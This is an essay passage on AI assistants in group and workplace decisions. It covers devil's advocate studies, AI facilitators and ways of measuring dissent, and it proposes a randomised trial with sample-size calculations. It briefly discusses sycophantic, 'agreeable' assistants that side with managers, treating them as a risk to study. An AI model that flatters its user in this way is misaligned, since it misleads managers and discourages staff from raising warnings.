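Organisations appointed people to argue against their plans long before AI could do it. The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in the sixteenth century began assigning someone to argue against candidates for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether an assigned critic has the same effect as someone who really disagrees.

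*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. Everyone initially favoured a low sum. Each participant then saw messages that appeared to come from the other three, but the researchers had written them in advance. In some groups, one of the three argued for a high sum. Participants believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were word for word the same in both cases.

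Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held. Being challenged by someone playing a part seems to have given them practice in defending that position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a sincere dissenter led people to more and better solutions to a management problem than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. The first advocate's real opinion was unknown, the second disagreed with the argument they made, and everyone knew that the third believed it. Nemeth's explanation is that role-playing shows no courage, and that people cannot hope to change the mind of someone who is acting.

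If sincerity matters this much, an AI instructed to object is at an obvious disadvantage, because it takes no risk and its users know it would argue the other side if asked. The seniors who ignored it reacted much as Nemeth would predict. But her experiments measured thoughts and solutions rather than a group's final decision, and other evidence is more favorable to assigned critics. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) describes three-person groups that repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Groups whose members already disagreed were less prone to keep backing a losing course when one member played devil's advocate. An artificial critic may therefore work worst in unanimous teams, which seem to need it most, and best in teams whose members already disagree.

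An AI devil's advocate also avoids some of the problems of a human one. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people struggle to argue convincingly for what they don't believe, and that constantly playing the opponent strains relationships. The buyer might refuse the role even if her manager offered it, but an assistant can play it every week without damaging its standing. The same paper cites an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate helped groups make better risk predictions under some conditions.

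An objection can also affect people it isn't meant to persuade. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, people went along with an obviously wrong majority about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts that the figure fell to about 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. Nemeth said in an interview for Schlitz's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a challenge to the majority "liberates people" even when the challenger is wrong. An AI's objection could make the buyer feel less alone even if it doesn't make the manager think. This account fits the juniors who were glad of the AI's company while their seniors ignored it.

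Nobody has shown that an AI ally frees people to disagree as much as Asch's human ally did. Asch's participants had only embarrassment to fear, whereas the buyer has a pay review to worry about. A colleague who backed her would share the manager's displeasure, but an assistant would leave her to face it alone.

### When a critical assistant leaves room for people

Making an assistant more critical is a common remedy for sycophancy, but in a meeting its criticism can either help the buyer or make it harder for her to speak up. Suppose it writes, "New suppliers sometimes deliver late. Have you considered that?" The manager replies that the contract has a penalty for lateness, and the team moves on, believing it has dealt with deliveries. The buyer knows that Alder has missed several deliveries, but to say so she would have to reopen a subject that her manager has just closed.

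If the assistant asks instead, "Has anyone here dealt with Alder before?", she can answer a question rather than start an argument. The assistant has no information about the missed deliveries, so it can only raise general objections. It may help most by getting the person who knows about them to speak.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI facilitator by asking 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each person's own information pointed to a different candidate, a setup known as a hidden profile. The AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It was not told which candidate was best. After each new message, it scored how useful each of these interventions would be and stayed silent unless one scored above 70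 out of 100.

| | No AI | AI writes privately to each member | AI writes to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Facts about the best candidate that only one member had and the group mentioned, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Decisions improved substantially. When the AI wrote to the whole group, members also shared more of the facts that only one of them knew, but the increase when it messaged them privately could be chance. This is the best evidence so far that an AI in the conversation can help a group use what its members know.

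The experiment is weaker evidence about dissent. Most groups received both summaries and devil's advocate messages, so the results can't show whether the challenges helped. Groups also counted as successful only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and with either version of the AI, the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were more than four times as high as without AI. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from persuading a last holdout. That is welcome when the holdout is wrong, but more frequent agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people find it easier to object. The participants were also equals who would all earn a bonus for finding the right answer, so they had good reason to share what they knew.

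An assistant that relays people's messages has a different problem, which also appeared in a real company. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, built an agent called Emily that privately asked people for feedback after a meeting and passed it on anonymously before the next one. It then asked the recipient to set a goal and remember a time they had fallen short of it. In a laboratory study with 28 people who already knew each other, speaking time became more balanced.

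At a small consulting firm, ten employees tried Emily in their regular meetings. Some were sceptical because they could not judge the feedback's credibility without knowing who sent it. They mostly ended up using Emily to reflect on their own conduct instead of sending criticism to colleagues. The sample was tiny and the feedback concerned how people behaved in meetings, not whether a plan was sound, but the difficulty resembles that of the juniors whose reworded objections carried little weight. Removing the buyer's name from a warning about Alder protects her, but it also removes the manager's best reason to believe it, which is that she worked for one of Alder's customers.

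A critical assistant could also discourage the buyer directly. If it questions whatever anyone writes, it will question her half-formed worry as readily as the manager's finished plan, and she has more to lose than the manager from being corrected in front of the team. A firm could reduce this risk by having the assistant challenge only the option that the group or its most senior member already favours. The firm could also have the assistant speak rarely and ask for missing information before raising objections.

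None of this helps if the manager ignores the assistant's questions. Some juniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment took the group's silence after a counterargument as a sign that there was less room for their own concerns. The researchers suggest requiring each member to reply briefly to the AI's challenge before a vote. Nobody has tested this, and a manager could meet the requirement with one dismissive line, but the buyer would at least get a turn to speak without having to ask for it.

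## Which workplace outcomes would show an effect

Researchers can read every objection in a 20-minute group chat and see what came of it. At work, the buyer may mention Alder's missed deliveries in a corridor, and it may take six months to find out whether she was right. A firm that wants to know how assistants affect its managers therefore has to decide beforehand what to record. It needs at least one measure each of the manager's conduct (the third step of the chain), the team's willingness to object (the fourth), and the decisions themselves (the fifth).

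The number of objections, which most firms would probably count first, can fall because staff are afraid, because plans have improved or because managers consult people less. Other measures would change differently in each case.

| | Staff are afraid | Plans are better | Managers ask less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for comments | Same | Same | Fewer |
| Objections per request | Fewer | Fewer | Same |
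| Psychological safety | Lower | Same | Same at first |
| Problems discovered after the decision | More | Fewer | More |

The first and last rows together would distinguish the three explanations, although the last takes months to fill in.

### What managers do with an objection

A firm can use agendas and messages to count how often managers ask for input. But the count would overstate how much input a manager seeks if they ask "Any concerns?" as a meeting is ending, or ask only the colleagues who usually agree. Recording whom the manager asked and whether the decision was still open would help, though reports of the field experiments on workplace communication did not include these details.

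A firm could also record the weight on advice, which is how far a manager moves toward someone else's estimate, as a share of the gap between their two estimates. If the manager expects Alder's first order to take 10 days, the buyer says 20, and the manager then plans for 13, the weight is (13 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.3.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described in neutral terms, 48% when the description suggested good advice, and 32% when it suggested poor advice. If an assistant's agreement taught a manager to think less of a colleague's judgement, a fall from 48% to 32% in how far the manager moved towards that colleague's advice would therefore be a large effect.

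When the adviser's figure equals the manager's, the measure's formula divides by zero, so researchers have to leave the case out. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, excluded 2.33% of its answers for this reason. A firm could have to exclude far more, particularly if staff learned to offer the figure the manager wanted. The average would then cover only the few people who still disagreed, and it could look good even though everyone else had stopped disagreeing.

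An average can also hide how a manager responds to suggestions. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* recounts a warning by the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick that a moderate average may come from a mixture of responses. A manager who moves 30% of the way toward every suggestion scores 0.3, as does one who adopts three suggestions in ten and ignores the other seven, but only the second regularly disregards people.

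Most seriously, a good assistant should lower the weight the manager gives the buyer's advice. Suppose the manager and the buyer were equally well informed and their errors were independent. If the assistant halves the typical size of the manager's error, the best weight on the buyer's advice falls from 0.5 to 0.2, because the manager's own figure is now much more reliable. The manager would then be right to listen less. The firm can check whether managers are listening too little by comparing final estimates with actual outcomes and testing whether more weight on the staff's figures would have brought the estimates closer.

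Decisions changed after an objection are a more relevant measure than revised numerical estimates, since few workplace disputes are about a number. But a manager can move a delivery date by a day to seem flexible, or give way to an objection that was wrong. Someone who doesn't know which assistant the manager used should therefore compare the plan before and after the objection and judge whether the change addressed it.

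The last measure of conduct is how managers rate employees who objected. Burris found that managers gave challengers lower ratings, but *Regulatory Fit Demonstrates That Prohibitive Voice Does Not Lead to Low Performance* notes that the wider evidence conflicts. In *I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe*, an experiment with healthcare workers, participants rated a nurse who suggested alternatives as contributing more to the team than one who did not, though the difference depended on how psychologically safe the participants felt.

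A poor rating after an employee objects to a manager is weak evidence that the manager has become less tolerant of disagreement, because the employee may have performed badly or the remark may have been careless. Stronger evidence would be that the same employees' ratings fell further after they objected to managers with an agreeable assistant than after they objected to managers with a neutral one.

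### What staff say and what they keep back

Psychological safety is the easiest team outcome to measure because questionnaires for it already exist. The version used in *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring dissent than Edmondson's original seven statements. It includes one item on whether members raise concerns about the team's plans or decisions, and another on whether the team looks for counterarguments.

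A team's average score for how safe its members feel can rise because low scorers leave. If six people in a team of eight score 5 out of 7 and two score 2, the average is 4.25. If the two low scorers resign, the average rises to 5.0 although nobody feels any safer. Firms should therefore track the same individuals over time and include the last answers of those who left.

Warnings need to be counted separately from ideas, since a loss of safety should affect warnings first. Surveys may not separate the two well. In *How Does Group Climate Foster or Hinder Employee Voice?*, employees' scores for promotive voice (ideas) and prohibitive voice (warnings) had a correlation of 0.78, so the two scores shared about 60% of their variation. Of the 76 studies covered by *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, six used a scale that covers only promotive voice,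 and six used the scale by Liang and colleagues, which measures the two separately. A firm using a promotive-only scale could stop getting warnings altogether and see no change in its score. Sorting the remarks in a sample of real meeting notes would take longer but would be more reliable.

The results also depend on who reports them. In *How Leader Narcissism Links to Team Voice Behavior*, team leaders rated how much their own employees spoke up. A manager whose assistant had made them less attentive might report fewer warnings even if staff were giving as many as before. MacMillan et al. studied the sending and the noticing of warnings as separate events, and a firm could do the same by asking both employees and managers. If an employee remembers giving four warnings and her manager remembers one, the manager may be failing to notice them.

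Another useful measure is the time until someone reports a problem. If Alder's first late delivery arrives on 3 March and the manager hears about it on 17 March, the delay is 14 days. This measure can mislead if some problems are never reported. Suppose staff used to report eight problems after 5 days and two embarrassing ones after 40, an average of 12 days. If they stop reporting the embarrassing ones, the average falls to 5 days and the team seems to have become more open. To avoid this, analysts can include unreported problems that later come to light through customer complaints or audits, and count their delay as at least the time until then. An assistant with access to delivery records might also spot late orders before any employee does, which would shorten the delay even if employees were no more willing to report problems.

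A firm should also put questions to colleagues who only watched someone speak up. In *Voice Echoes*, a review of how speaking up affects the people involved, Nieberle and Fladerer describe how the responses of the speaker, co-workers and managers affect one another. They note that scholars have only recently begun to study these consequences, so a firm has few established figures to compare with its own.

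### What becomes of a concern

There are records of what happens after someone speaks up at work. Romney, Newton and Ulrich (2025), in *Putting Out Burning Fires*, followed 555 occasions over four years on which employees of a high-speed transit system raised an idea or a problem, and found that supervisors acted on warnings because they seemed urgent. Tamme and Levin (2026), in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, report that supervisors implemented 83.1% of the urgent ones, compared with 71.1% on average. A second study asked people to recall such occasions, and those focused on preventing losses felt a stronger sense of urgency.

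Romney and colleagues started from a puzzling finding in earlier research that supervisors respond more negatively to warnings than to ideas, yet still act on the warnings. A manager can drop Alder because of the buyer's objection and still resent her for raising it. A firm that tracked only what managers implemented would count this as a success and miss why she keeps quiet next time.

The high rates at which managers act on concerns may also partly reflect which concerns employees chose to raise. If people become warier, they will probably hold back their doubtful objections first and keep raising the ones nobody could refuse. The share that managers act on would then rise as dissent declined. It is safer to measure the number of concerns as well as the share acted on, and to have outsiders judge how contentious each concern was.

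Sample size is also a problem. The transit system took four years to collect 555 concerns, and researchers would need nearly 700 (about 348 under each of two kinds of assistant) to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the implementation rate from 71% to 61%. They would need more if managers differ in how often they agree to things.

What happens to concerns is still worth recording, because the effects continue after the decision. Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues write in *Voice is not enough* that frontline healthcare staff whose ideas go unheard are more likely to burn out and less likely to join later efforts at change.

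Reversed decisions are harder to interpret. A manager who drops Alder a week after the buyer's warning has listened, but one who waits through three months of empty shelves may have had no choice. A manager who never admits the mistake reverses nothing and therefore looks best in a simple count of reversals. The date of the first objection and the money spent by the time of the reversal would distinguish these cases.

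Departures of dissenters are a weak measure because they are rare and ambiguous. *Different Workplace Currencies and Employee Voice* cites earlier research that links speaking up with lower voluntary turnover, so objectors might normally be expected to stay longer than their silent colleagues. But someone who has already accepted another job has less to lose by being frank. If 130 of a firm's 800 employees object to something in a year and 12% of those leave, that makes about 16 people, and the number could easily be 9 or 23 by chance.

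### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Many firms already know who uses AI, so the cheapest study would compare teams whose managers use an assistant with teams whose managers don't. But the two groups may have differed before any of the managers started using an assistant.

Reich and colleagues surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm, 56% of whom used AI tools in their work. Each additional point of psychological safety was associated with 1.30 times the odds of using AI, which would raise a 56% likelihood of use to about 62%. Among people who already used AI, safety had no clear link with how often or for how long they had used it. The researchers suggest that trying an unfamiliar tool exposes what a person doesn't know, so people do it more readily where mistakes go unpunished.

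If feeling safer leads people to use AI, anyone who finds that AI users feel safer and concludes that AI made them so has the order backwards. A single survey can't show which came first. The odds ratio and the spread of scores imply that AI users scored about 0.1 points higher than non-users, a d of roughly 0.16. If that gap existed before they started using AI, it could almost completely hide a harmful effect of the same size. The survey covered employees' own use rather than their managers', so the gap for managers could be larger or smaller.

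Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used a panel of more than 30,000 American employees whom Gallup surveyed repeatedly between 2023 and early 2026. By the end of 2025, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI at least a few times a week, about twice the share among staff without leadership duties. Employees who trusted their leaders used AI slightly more. Those who said their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use it often, and employees who had recently received meaningful feedback were more likely to report such a strategy. Teams that use a lot of AI therefore tend to have managers who talk to them, so simply comparing teams by AI use would attribute the effects of the managers' habits to the software.

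Another of Makridis's results shows how much this can matter. Frequent AI use was associated with higher engagement at work mainly where employees reported a clear strategy. In the simplest analysis, the association was 0.21 standard deviations more favourable when employees reported a clear strategy. When Makridis compared the same people over time, that difference fell to 0.06. Most of the original association apparently came from differences between people rather than from changes in their circumstances. Even the smaller figure leaves the direction of causation unclear, because employees who become more motivated may go looking for new tools.

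Gallup asks employees whether their opinions seem to count at work, which comes close to measuring tolerance for disagreement. A fall in that score after a manager began using an AI assistant would be worth knowing about. However, Gallup's panel follows individuals and has no direct identifier for their employers, so researchers can't readily match an employee's answer to her manager's use of AI.

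The bias can also run the other way. A manager who dislikes contradiction may take to an assistant sooner than one who enjoys an argument. The staff of heavy users would then feel less safe, and the firm would blame the assistant even though the manager's temperament came first. Because the two biases push in opposite directions, researchers can't correct for them by always adjusting the estimate the same way, but assigning assistants at random removes both.

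### A proposed experiment on who listens

Tamme and Levin have proposed a randomised study that would record several of these outcomes together among about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm. One group would have no structured way of giving feedback, a second would have surveys and a human coach, and a third would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent. The researchers would follow participants' performance ratings for three to six months. Their paper, dated February 2026, contains no results.

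They propose that being listened to both passes information to people who can use it and shows speakers that they matter. An AI listener might be better than a human at passing on information, because it can ask everyone every week and sort the answers, but worse at showing speakers that they matter. To separate the two effects, the researchers would count how many suggestions each consultant made and how many the firm implemented, sort them into promotive and prohibitive, and measure well-being separately. This design could detect a case where the buyer tells an AI agent about Alder and the firm changes its plan, but she still feels that nobody heard her.

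The proposal is about using AI to hear employees' concerns, not to advise their manager. It could show whether employees raise more concerns when software prompts them, but not whether a manager used to agreement reacts worse to those concerns.

About 80% of the consultants in the firm's existing survey already work with a human coach, so putting some of them in the group without one may mean taking their coach away. They might then speak up less out of annoyance, which could complicate the results. And if the researchers assigned individuals rather than whole teams, a suggestion from one consultant could improve the project for teammates in the other groups, which would shrink the differences between groups.

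Such data can be patchy. At the firm, 60% of consultants responded to the weekly survey in 2025, and about 19% of surveys contained a written comment. If the people who feel least safe are also the least likely to answer, the survey will overstate safety most on the teams where people feel least safe.

### A trial with three kinds of assistant

A direct test would randomly assign each manager at several large firms one of three versions of the same model, then observe their teams. The agreeable version would side with its user about as much as ordinary commercial assistants do, the neutral one would present considerations evenly, and the challenging one would question the manager's plans. All three would have access to the same company information. A fourth group would wait six months before getting an assistant, so the trial could also test whether managers ask colleagues less often when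 they have one.

The trial needs a way to compare managers whose staff object at different rates. At the start and end of the trial, each manager could review the same written plan, estimate its cost, and then read the same objection from an employee at another firm. Even managers whose own teams had stopped objecting would then have an objection to respond to. The researchers would record how much weight each manager gave the objection and how they rated the person who made it.

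For the team's psychological safety, researchers have to allow for the fact that people who share a manager tend to give similar answers. Eight such people provide less information than eight strangers. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

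The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Each team has n people, and ρ is the within-team correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.15, the expression in square brackets equals 1 + 7 × 0.15 = 2.05, so the trial needs about twice as many people as it would if teammates' answers were unrelated.

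| | d = 0.2 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People per group if teammates' answers were unrelated | 392 | 1,570 |
| People per group after multiplying by 2.05 | 805 | 3,218 |
| Teams of eight per group | 101 | about 402 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many teams. A trial with four groups would need 404 teams and about 3,200 employees to detect the larger effect, and about 1,600 teams and nearly 13,000 employees to detect the smaller one. The 2,000 consultants in Tamme and Levin's proposal would make 250 teams of eight. A trial that divided those teams among three groups could detect an effect of about 0.22 if everyone answered.

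A correlation of 0.15 is also somewhat optimistic. *A question of time* measured psychological safety repeatedly in the same teams and reports values from 0.14 to 0.26, and *The Enactment of Knowledge Sharing* reports 0.213. At 0.26, the trial would need 139 teams per group instead of 101. For team voice, *How Leader Narcissism Links to Team Voice Behavior* reports 0.41, which would require 190 teams per group. Part of that correlation may come from the leaders, since each rated all of their own employees and some people rate generously. Surveying teams before the trial and adjusting for those scores is arguably the most effective way to lower the correlation, as Rutterford and colleagues note.

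The effect on the team may be smaller than d = 0.2, which is about the size of the fall in satisfaction with other people in the three-week study of private life. In that study, the people who used the assistant answered the questions themselves. Here, the assistant would have to change the manager's conduct before it could affect staff. If an agreeable assistant changed managers' conduct by 0.2 standard deviations, and conduct had a correlation of 0.3 with how safe staff felt, the effect on staff would be only 0.06. Detecting that would take more than 1,100 teams per group.

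It makes sense, then, to look at managers before teams. But each team has only one manager, so a group of 101 teams provides 101 managers. That is enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.39 on their conduct, but detecting d = 0.2 would take a group of 393. Measuring each manager's response to ten standard objections instead of one would make their average response less noisy, so a study could detect a smaller change with the same number of managers.

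The three views predict different results.

| View | Agreeable compared with neutral | Challenging compared with neutral | Any assistant compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant agreement makes managers less willing to hear dissent | Less weight on objections and lower ratings for objectors, followed by lower psychological safety | No worse, perhaps better | Worse with the agreeable version |
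| AI support makes managers more open | More weight on objections and higher ratings for objectors, mainly among managers who doubted themselves | No better, perhaps worse | Better with the agreeable version |
| Colleagues are asked less often, not tolerated less | No difference | No difference | Fewer requests for comments, but the same response to objections |

The second view also holds that employees speak up more when they have assistants of their own. The researchers could test this by giving assistants to the employees in a randomly chosen half of the teams in each group.

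More than one view could be right. Managers with any of the three assistants might ask for fewer comments, and those with the agreeable one might also respond worse to the comments they got. Timing would help separate these effects. Requests for comments could fall within weeks, as soon as managers found the assistant convenient. What managers expect from people should change more slowly, and the team's psychological safety should change last. If safety fell before the managers' own conduct changed, something other than the assistant would be the more likely cause.

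A finding of no difference would also be informative, within limits. With 101 teams in each group, the margin of error for the difference in psychological safety would be about 0.14 standard deviations either way. If the estimate were zero, a true effect of 0.2 would be unlikely, but an effect of 0.1 would still be quite possible.
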